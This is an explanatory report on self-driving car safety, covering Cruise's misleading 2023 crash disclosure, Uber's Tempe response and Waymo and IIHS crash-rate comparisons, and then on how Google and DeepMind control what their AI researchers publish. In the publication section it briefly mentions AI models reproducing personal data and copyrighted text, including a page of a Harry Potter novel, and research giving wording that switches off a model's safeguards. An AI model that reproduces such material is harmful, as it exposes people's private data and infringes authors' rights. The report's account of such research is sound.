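The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had its own conflict of interest, because Cruise and General Motors were jointly its clients. This makes its criticism of Cruise fairly credible, since lawyers have little to gain from exaggerating their clients' faults. Its conclusion about intent deserves more caution, because the firm didn't interview any of the regulators and relied mainly on Cruise's documents and the memories of Cruise's staff. It also left the safety of the cars to engineers.

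Smith (2024) argued in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that, whatever happened in the meetings with regulators, Cruise misled the public and at some point began to do so intentionally. The documents support him, because managers who knew about the dragging did not correct the statement about a "complete stop". In a later agreement with the US Justice Department, Cruise went further than its lawyers had. It admitted to submitting a false report on the crash to influence the federal investigation, and accepted a fine.

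Shortly after noon on 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked at a meeting whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer, who ran the business and had the final say, decided that the data didn't justify it, given the cars' overall record. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. That was defensible, since Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles and this was the first injury to a pedestrian. But the crash's rarity didn't settle how the cars would behave if another person ended up under one.

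Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely operated independently of General Motors, and nothing suggests that the parent company ordered anyone to conceal the dragging. Smith points to evidence that General Motors pushed for disclosure, since Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA only after consulting General Motors, and "at the urging of GM". The published report covers Cruise's conduct in detail, but it includes nothing more about that exchange and nothing about internal discussions at General Motors, which funded Cruise.

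### Is fear of a crash enough to make owners careful?

Owners have strong reasons to pay for safety even if they care only about money. A crash can bring lawsuits, lost permits and years of bad publicity, and a parent company has more to lose than a subsidiary that has yet to make a profit. General Motors also had to deal with NHTSA about the ordinary cars it sold, which may be why it wanted a fuller report than Cruise's managers did.

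Uber's behaviour after the Tempe crash also supports the argument. It stopped all tests on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also created a separate safety department under an experienced manager. Uber's radars did conflict with Volvo's emergency braking, but engineers had changed the radars' frequency so that the braking could stay on. Uber and Volvo solved this problem in less than nine months once they had a strong enough reason.

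Uber restricted the new tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, its updated software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself and knew which crash the software had to avoid, so the result is much weaker evidence than Thatcham's test of the Volvo.

Cruise made similar changes. It stopped driving its cars nationwide, recalled the software and created the post of chief safety officer, according to its statement. Its chief executive left, and nine others, including legal and safety leaders, left in December 2023. Cruise also brought in General Motors managers to help run its legal, government and communications work.

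Most of these measures came after somebody had died or been seriously injured. A company saves money every day it goes without a second operator, but the harm it risks isn't visible until a crash. Uber's supervisors could have learned from their own videos that operators were using their phones, but nobody was going to sue the company just for leaving the videos unwatched.

Liability also depends on who was at fault for a crash, and a company can sometimes prevent a crash that someone else causes. In Tempe, the NTSB listed the victim's drug impairment and her crossing away from a crosswalk among the contributing factors, along with Uber's failures. In San Francisco, the Nissan's driver caused the first collision, and Cruise's executives focused so much on that point that they left out that their own car had then dragged the pedestrian. A company that worries mainly about blame may focus on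 showing that somebody else was at fault, which doesn't help the injured person or teach engineers elsewhere how to stop a car from dragging someone.

Concern for reputation can even make a company less honest. Cruise's communications chief advised against updating the media because he didn't want to prompt more news coverage. On 5 October, a Forbes reporter asked directly about the dragging, and Cruise decided not to answer. Forbes reported it the next day anyway, citing a San Francisco politician. Cruise's silence protected its reputation for three days, but probably did far more damage in the end than an early admission would have.

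Fear of losing a permit works better when a regulator questions companies before they start testing. Arizona did not require Uber to apply before testing or to explain how it would keep its operators attentive. NHTSA invited companies to submit safety assessments, but submission was voluntary and the agency published no evaluations of them. Uber published its first assessment in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and it criticised Arizona for failing to introduce a proper approval process even after the death.

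California had more power over Cruise because the company needed a driverless permit, which the DMV suspended over poor disclosure as well as dangerous driving. Within three months of the suspension, Cruise had lost its chief executive and laid off nearly a quarter of its employees. The threat of suspension gives an owner a reason to care about candour, but it depends on the regulator finding out about poor disclosure. In this case, the DMV needed a tip from another agency.

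### When an owner stops paying

General Motors eventually stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars. The crash and the suspension had made the business much harder to justify, but robotaxis were also expensive and faced strong competition, so the crash alone doesn't explain the withdrawal.

An owner's departure can also end safety work that was going well. After the Tempe crash, Uber began to introduce a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. Uber expected to finish by 2024 but sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, well before then. Argo AI closed after Ford and Volkswagen stopped backing it. Engineers take their experience to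 new employers, but driving records, internal test results and unfinished studies normally belong to the company or its buyer, which has little reason to publish them.

The two crashes are better documented publicly than most of the programmes' ordinary work because outsiders insisted on it. The NTSB's report describes the car's eleven cameras and eight radars, including the radars' range, and lists how the software interpreted its surroundings at each stage. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to file Quinn Emanuel's report. The attached technical analysis, by the consulting firm Exponent, is much less useful to other engineers because Cruise blacked out many passages. Smith notes that Cruise removed even the number of cameras on the car. He accepts that competitors might want such details but thinks hiding them made Cruise look less trustworthy.

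University research can outlast its sponsor more easily if the researchers may publish it. Car companies have supported universities in different ways. Uber formed a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and then hired many of its robotics researchers, who became as dependent on Uber as its other employees. Toyota gave grants to Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which left researchers in university jobs but let the company decide which proposals to support. Several companies share the cost of Berkeley DeepDrive, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

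When several companies share a project's cost, it is harder for one of them to end it by withdrawing. But carmakers have some interests in common, and may all prefer research that improves their cars to research that questions whether the cars are ready. Berkeley's researchers have published BDD100K, a large collection of labelled driving videos that other researchers can keep using even if every sponsor leaves.

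## How far can a car company's own crash studies be trusted?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. On its safety page, Waymo claims they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. Waymo's own researchers chose the method, and Waymo supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check part of the work, because the crash reports are public and Waymo lists the ones it counted. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used a different method to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

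### What counts as a crash

Since July 2021, an order from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report a crash if the car's automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that hurt someone or do more than about $1,000 of damage. Many don't report even those, for example to avoid higher insurance premiums. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

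Data from *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), show how much Waymo's comparison with human drivers depends on which crashes we count. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the federal reports over about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in police records, so Waymo looks 83% worse. If we count only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 64 remain and Waymo looks 68% better. If we also drop the doubtful cases, 25 remain and Waymo looks 88% better.

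Waymo's researchers partly correct for the mismatch by raising the human figure. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 makes the human injury crash rate about 47% higher. Waymo still applies this correction on its safety page. Without it, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The correction is reasonable, since people are known to under-report crashes, but the estimate is based on national data. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily calculate a margin of error for the estimate.

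Another solution is to compare only severe crashes, which people rarely hide. In June 2025, Waymo refocused its safety page on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). These outcomes are easier to compare reliably and matter most to the people in the crash, but they also tend to make Waymo look better. In the 2023 study, the reduction was 80% for injury crashes but only 55% for all police-reported crashes. Waymo still offers figures for minor crashes as a download.

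Mistakes can also count against the company. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi company's record is of the second kind, because it counts every crash that one of its cars was in. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's record with the lower number would hold it to a standard that average drivers don't meet.

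### Which drivers, on which roads

The human benchmark also depends on where and when people drive. Waymo and IIHS both left freeways out of the human figures, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets and Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the period IIHS studied. Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the parts of a city where its cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes, so this usually raises the human rate. Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the mileage data are annual averages. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so this may make Waymo's cars look worse than they are if they do a lot of night driving.

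Readers can't use these adjustments to judge how the cars would do elsewhere. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

People disagree more about which drivers to compare the cars with. Waymo uses the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired, looking at a phone or driving old cars. Some critics think that beating this average mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

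The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary driving with robotaxis would reduce crashes. It is less useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, experienced taxi driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while paying attention. This is a real obstacle, and IIHS also used the average driver.

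Waymo simulates an attentive driver and checks whether its cars avoid crashes as well as that driver would. In June 2026, it presented a model called ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model works. The simulated driver constantly predicts what another car might do, and at first assumes that the other car will mostly follow the rules of the road. If events start to go badly, for example because a collision becomes likely, a quantity called surprise builds up. When surprise passes a threshold, the simulated driver makes a new plan, such as braking or swerving.

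In one simulation, the car in front braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to decide on a new plan and 0.2 seconds to move from one pedal to the other, so it began to slow down after 1.4 seconds. A company that compares its cars with such a model has an interest in longer delays, because they make its cars look better by comparison.

The same is true of how well the model plans. In another test, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane at an angle that left no obvious escape. Most people crashed when they faced this in a driving simulator, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. When Schumann and colleagues had it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. They had a good reason to keep the weaker planner, because they wanted to reproduce human behaviour. But they had only 21 or 22 human drives for each version of the test,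 so the data don't determine the right number of plans very precisely.

The researchers fitted the model by hand to human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it without changes on a third, using data from a separate Canadian study. This reduces the risk that they tuned the model until it gave the answer they wanted. Waymo calls the result a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver, which may be a little generous because the model copies ordinary participants, including their crashes.

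Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Waymo, which also funded part of the lead author's research through TU Delft. The authors disclose this, along with two patent applications that may cover the techniques. Other researchers can download the code and change the settings, although the licence forbids commercial use. The paper is about how closely the model matches people, so it doesn't show how often Waymo's cars do better than the model.

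### Why deaths are so hard to compare

Fatal crashes matter most, but they are so rare that even a large fleet provides little data. Suppose human driving causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US average in the mid-2010s. If a company's cars were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance that they would drive n miles without a death is

P = e^(−rn), where r = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000.

To say with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, the company needs this chance to be no more than 5%. Setting P to 0.05 gives

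n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

The company would have to drive all of those miles without a death. Mobileye's assumptions lead to a much shorter distance, 30 million miles. This is partly because Mobileye took human drivers to be about three times as dangerous, and partly because 30 million miles is only the distance in which one fatal accident would be expected.

Waymo had nearly reached 275 million miles by June 2026, but one of its cars had been involved in a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, the Arizona news site tucson.com reported in *Data*. The calculation counts a death regardless of who was to blame. With one death, a company needs about 435 million miles to reach the same level of confidence, and with more deaths it needs even more miles.

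This is one reason Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for average drivers over the same distance. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. But the difference is mostly evidence about serious injuries, and a car could in principle prevent many of those without preventing deaths at the same rate.

A short record without deaths is weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. In the IIHS data, none of Waymo's crashes over 50 million miles killed anyone, but average drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes.

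### What Waymo and its partners have published

In 2016, before its car project became Waymo, Google commissioned a crash comparison from Virginia Tech. The researchers used recordings from private cars fitted with cameras and sensors instead of relying on people to report their own crashes. Kusano and colleagues list the resulting human rate as 20.2 crashes per million miles, nearly five times the national rate in police records. Google had an interest in a high human rate because it makes a self-driving car look better. But a high rate is also to be expected when cameras record every bump, and the method suits a comparison with self-driving cars whose owners must report nearly every contact.

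The choice of human drivers for comparison matters even when researchers use cameras to count crashes. Another group recorded vehicles that mostly carried ride-hailing passengers in San Francisco and found 64.9 crashes per million miles. The crash rates in the two camera studies differ by a factor of three, partly because one study covers all kinds of roads across the country and the other covers only streets in a crowded city. Someone could therefore make a robotaxi look good or bad by choosing which study to compare it with.

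Kusano and colleagues used both figures, along with police records. All seven authors worked at Waymo. They studied 7.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023, taking the crashes from the federal reports. Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, and 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.68.

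For crashes of any severity, the researchers found a statistically significant reduction in three comparisons and no significant difference in three others. They called the result inconclusive, to their credit, when they could have left minor crashes out. In about half of the Waymo collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. When these were excluded, nearly all the comparisons favoured Waymo, but the researchers could not exclude equally minor collisions from the human data.

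Six of the same Waymo researchers later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Both studies appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Reviewers can object to a benchmark or ask for another test, but they would have no independent record of how far the cars had driven.

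Waymo also worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. At least four of its six authors were Waymo employees, and Waymo published it. A crash counts if somebody claims money for it, so neither Waymo nor the police decide what to include. The researchers also compared Waymo's cars with the latest generation of human-driven vehicles, which partly answers the objection about old cars. Quartz describes Waymo's research, including the Swiss Re comparison, as peer-reviewed, but Waymo's safety page lists that comparison as still under review. Swiss Re's participation makes the findings somewhat more credible, although a robotaxi company could be a valuable customer for Swiss Re.

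The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) makes it harder for researchers to choose a convenient method. It gives guidance on problems such as under-reporting, and it recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles between crashes. Waymo's researchers say they designed their studies to comply with it, and they published an assessment of their own compliance. But Waymo employees were among the checklist's 15 authors, and so were Eric Teoh and David Kidd, two of the three researchers who did the IIHS study. The checklist's advice seems sensible, and outsiders can apply it too, but Waymo and IIHS may overlook the same problems when they both follow it.

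### How the insurance institute checked Waymo's record

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors and Cruise had each reported the same Cruise crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation off, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two with descriptions too incomplete to use, which left 736 crashes involving several companies.

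The three researchers read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They counted every crash in which an airbag went off, but not those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They classed 159 of the 736 crashes (22%) as reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them with no human driver.

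Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The researchers combined police records from the same urban areas and years with federal mileage estimates and got a rate of 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance in the count of 64, Waymo's true rate is probably between about 0.99 and 1.63 per million miles, and even 1.63 is 60% below the human rate.

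| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

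We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result, because with only two crashes the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. San Francisco is more interesting, because Waymo drove a lot there and its advantage was much smaller. The same calculation for the 25 crashes there gives a range of about 1.0 to 2.3, just below the human rate of 2.40.

Phoenix accounts for more than half of Waymo's miles, and Arizona requires drivers to report damage above $300, whereas the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000. This may make human drivers in Phoenix look worse. But the mix of cities has little effect on the overall result. Human drivers covering the same number of miles in each city as Waymo would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is still 67% fewer.

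The researchers acknowledge that the weakest part of their method is their judgement about which crashes to count. But their conclusion would change only if they had wrongly excluded a large share of the crashes they left out. Waymo's crash rate would have matched the human rate at about 203 crashes, so 139 of the 308 driverless crashes they left out would have to have been excluded wrongly.

Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against signs in the reports that police were involved. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they called reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest, and concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes. That seems too optimistic, since by these percentages police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, and the researchers counted only 159. But police can attend a crash without anyone filing a report, and 20 or so extra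 crashes would hardly change the result.

The results by type of crash are less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but this finding depends on only two Waymo crashes. They collided with cyclists 1.19 times as often as human drivers did, but there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could be anything from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. On its safety page, which covers many more miles, Waymo reports nine crashes that injured a cyclist where average drivers would have had 65.

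### Do the two sets of figures agree?

Waymo and IIHS calculate injury crash rates differently. IIHS counted only crashes that people might have reported to the police, and put those with an unknown degree of injury in a separate category. Waymo counts any alleged injury and raises the crash rate for human drivers to allow for under-reporting. The IIHS data end in 2024 and Waymo's in June 2026. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

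| City | IIHS, Waymo cars | IIHS, human drivers | Safety page, Waymo cars | Safety page, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| All cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Overall, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo claims 82% fewer. The two results match less closely than these percentages do, because Waymo's crash rates are more than twice those of IIHS for both self-driving cars and human drivers. Waymo's total also includes Atlanta.

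The two injury rates for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five. IIHS used a rate for the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the city during the study. Waymo used a rate for the city, then adjusted it for under-reporting and for the streets where its cars drive most. Even before these adjustments, Kusano and colleagues' injury rate for the city was 3.98, about three times the IIHS figure for the wider area. IIHS probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. But Waymo's figure of 90% fewer injuries there depends heavily on its own model of where crashes happen, and an outsider would want to test that model before relying on the figure.

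Injury rates also favour driverless cars because they are often empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Only six of those had a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the Waymo had passengers. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it could disappear if empty robotaxis add enough traffic.

IIHS paid for its own study, and insurers fund IIHS. It isn't obvious which result insurers would prefer, because they save money when there are fewer crashes but could lose customers if people give up their cars. IIHS also has some ties to Waymo. Both worked on the RAVE checklist, and Waymo's safety page quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company's openness, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". None of this means that the researchers favoured Waymo, and they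 counted every doubtful crash against it.

A more serious limit on their independence is that the mileage came from Waymo. If Waymo had exaggerated it, its crash rate would look too low and IIHS could not have noticed. But to hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers, Waymo would have had to report 50 million miles after driving only about 16 million. The crash descriptions also came from the companies, and nearly all the descriptions had some details blacked out. A federal duty to report doesn't guarantee an honest account, as Cruise showed in 2023. The IIHS study is still good evidence that Waymo is right that its cars crash less often than human drivers, and probably right about roughly how much less often. Two of its researchers had found a similar difference in 2017, estimating that Google's cars crashed 64% less often than human drivers.

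### Companies that publish no mileage

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies publish very little or none, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable or possibly reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but these numbers don't show which company's cars were safer. Zoox may have had fewer crashes only because it drove less.

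News reports about Waymo have the same problem. Infobae found 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, but a growing fleet can have more crashes even if each car becomes safer, and many of the crashes were minor. About 10.7% of Waymo's reported crashes in the year to May 2026 involved an injury, according to tucson.com.

Voluntary disclosure also gives a misleading picture of the industry, because a company with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage than one with a bad record. Waymo could stop publishing if its results got worse. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its mileage by month and place and whether a human was supervising. They would also like a rule against blacking out an entire crash description. Their method took so much reading that they don't think anyone can keep using it as fleets grow.

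Tesla publishes the average number of miles between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance software. A person supervises the software and can step in before a crash, so the figures describe the driver and the software together. Critics also object that people use driver assistance disproportionately on highways, where crashes are less frequent, and that Tesla compares fairly new cars with a national fleet that includes old ones. Outsiders would need much more detailed data to correct for these differences.

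Miles between crashes can also be a misleading measure. The RAVE checklist gives the example of one system that averages a million miles between crashes against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another that averages 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first prevents a quarter of crashes and the second prevents half.

### Harm that crash rates leave out

A car can drive dangerously without hitting anything. Waymo's cars, for example, have illegally passed stopped school buses. If no child is crossing at that moment, there is no crash to report, and the mile still counts towards the car's good safety record. Engineers and regulators can still learn from the violation, because the same mistake might kill someone the next time.

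Robotaxis can also get in the way of emergency workers. In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), a site that copies articles from The Verge. Such a delay could do more harm than a dozen minor collisions, but these incidents rarely appear in the federal data, so Waymo's safety figures don't reflect them.

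Phil Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to how companies advertise the figures than to the figures themselves. Waymo states alongside its crash comparison that the comparison doesn't establish that its cars are safe enough, and that it makes that decision through its safety case. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a robotaxi service safe.

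Cities could fill some of these gaps without asking Waymo for data. Fire departments know when a robotaxi has blocked an ambulance, and school buses often carry cameras that record cars passing illegally. If cities published records of these incidents in a common format, researchers could compare them with Waymo's mileage in each city. They would also need similar records for human drivers, who also block ambulances and pass school buses illegally.

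## How do companies control what their safety researchers publish?

Companies review their researchers' papers before publication, often for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets. But reviewers can also remove embarrassing findings, and someone who reads only the published paper can't tell which was removed. If a company decides not to release a study at all, outsiders have nothing to check and usually don't know it exists. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, for example, could check Waymo's crash rate only because Waymo publishes its mileage.

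### From draft to release

Publication review usually begins when researchers send a draft to managers or other reviewers inside the company, who may consult lawyers or security staff and ask for changes. The researchers revise the paper until the company approves it, delays it or refuses permission. The paper goes to a journal or conference only after the company approves it, so peer reviewers don't see what the company cut.

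Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. To explain why a model misbehaves, researchers may have to describe how their company built it, which would help competitors. Even a company that invites outside scrutiny may withhold such details. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, access to its systems much like an employee's. It told employees to share information with them, but not model architectures, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

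Privacy is another good reason for review. Researchers who find that a model repeats personal data can report how often it does so without printing anybody's phone number. A paper might also help attackers, for example by giving the exact words that switch off a model's safeguards, so researchers often tell the developer first and publish after it has had time to fix the fault. A short delay does little harm, but if the fault is never made public, other developers whose models share it may never hear of it.

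One way to judge a company reviewer's request is to ask whether the reviewer would have made it if the finding had flattered the company. Trade secrets need protecting whatever the finding, but a request for a more cheerful tone only makes sense when the finding is unfavourable. Readers can rarely apply this test because they don't see the drafts, though Reuters reporters saw some of Google's in 2020.

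### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google added a second round of review for papers on "sensitive topics". Google already checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. The new procedure asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters described the procedure that December, using internal messages and interviews with researchers, in an article that Insurance Journal republished as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

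The list had dozens of topics, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, insurance and self-driving vehicles. According to an internal page, apparently harmless projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Some of these topics need expert advice. But a scientist who expects a long negotiation with lawyers and publicists may choose another subject, so a review like this can influence what researchers study as well as what they write.

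Self-driving vehicles were an awkward topic for Google because its parent company also owned Waymo. Reuters described changes to three papers, none of them about cars, and didn't say whether Waymo's own researchers had to follow the same procedure.

| Subject of the paper | Before the changes | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's | Mentioned YouTube and warned of disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation | Mentioned no Google products and said the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diverse content |
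| Software for understanding a foreign language | Referred to mistakes made by Google Translate | Softened the reference, but said that the researchers had reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations |
| AI that reproduces personal data and copyrighted text | Said that this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | Kept the finding but left out the legal risks |

The reviewers' request on the third paper is defensible, because computer scientists may get the law wrong and a company has reason to worry that someone will quote its employees against it in court. The paper kept its central finding, including an example in which the AI produced a page of a Harry Potter novel, but lost passages that would have explained why the finding mattered. One employee described the review as a "long-haul", and it took more than 100 emails.

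The changes to the paper on recommendations are harder to justify, because the published version describes benefits where the draft described dangers. A senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but also not to hide from the real challenges. The reviewers changed what readers would conclude from the data, though nothing in Reuters' account suggests that they altered the data itself. An outsider who repeated the experiments would therefore not discover the change.

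Google declined to comment on the article. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, said the same month that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Three papers would be less than 1.5% of those, but the reporters could count only the cases that somebody had told them about.

### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. Gebru left in December 2020 during a dispute over a paper arguing that AI that imitates human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish the paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought it forward. Reuters couldn't establish whether the paper had gone through Google's sensitive-topics review.

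Dean objected that the paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them. A peer reviewer might say the same and ask the authors to add the missing research, but authors who disagree with a reviewer can take the paper to another journal. Gebru couldn't do that and keep her job, because the objection came from her employer.

Mitchell had told Reuters there would be "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked suitable research on grounds unrelated to high-quality peer review. Google dismissed her in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about inequality at Google and its treatment of Gebru. Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a rule about documents while trying to expose a problem.

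That month, Google's research managers promised staff a new process by the end of June, Reuters reported. A questionnaire would be used to sort projects by risk, and most papers wouldn't need extra review. Dean had already said that too many checks could become "cumbersome". A clearer process would save researchers time, but it wouldn't settle the main complaint that people responsible for Google's reputation could influence its findings.

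### Google DeepMind's rules on publication

By 2025 Google also had reason to hold back papers that could help competitors build better chatbots. That April, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. The company said its updated policies still let its teams publish and contribute to the wider research community.

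An embargo on competitive grounds doesn't depend on whether a finding is embarrassing, so it passes the test better than a request for a positive tone. It can still do harm when it delays a safety paper, because developers replace their models so often that a paper about a fault may appear after most users have moved to a newer model. The line between safety and product research is also unclear, as reinforcement learning from human feedback showed, so a rule meant to protect commercial secrets could easily apply to safety papers too.

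### Alex Turner's objection to a defence contract

Researchers also write documents for their employers that aren't meant as papers, such as warnings and policy proposals. These normally stay private unless the author leaves. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, after working on AI safety there for more than two years, and in July he published a long account of his reasons, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

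Turner objected to Google's contract with the Pentagon. When DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military use of its technology, according to Hassabis, and in 2018 the laboratory pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google removed the relevant prohibitions from its own AI principles in February 2025. Early in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to enforce them. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says that he sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, and that they never answered him. Google signed the deal a few weeks later without announcing it internally, and he heard about it through a group on the messaging app Signal.

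Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas. Google also said it still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that the contract says the system isn't intended for those purposes, but also that Google can't veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The contract therefore states Google's position but, as Turner argues, gives the company little power to enforce it.

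Turner had no new job when he left and says he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so he had no obvious financial reason to criticise Google. About 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees had signed a petition against classified work in April. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, also resigned over military contracts in October.

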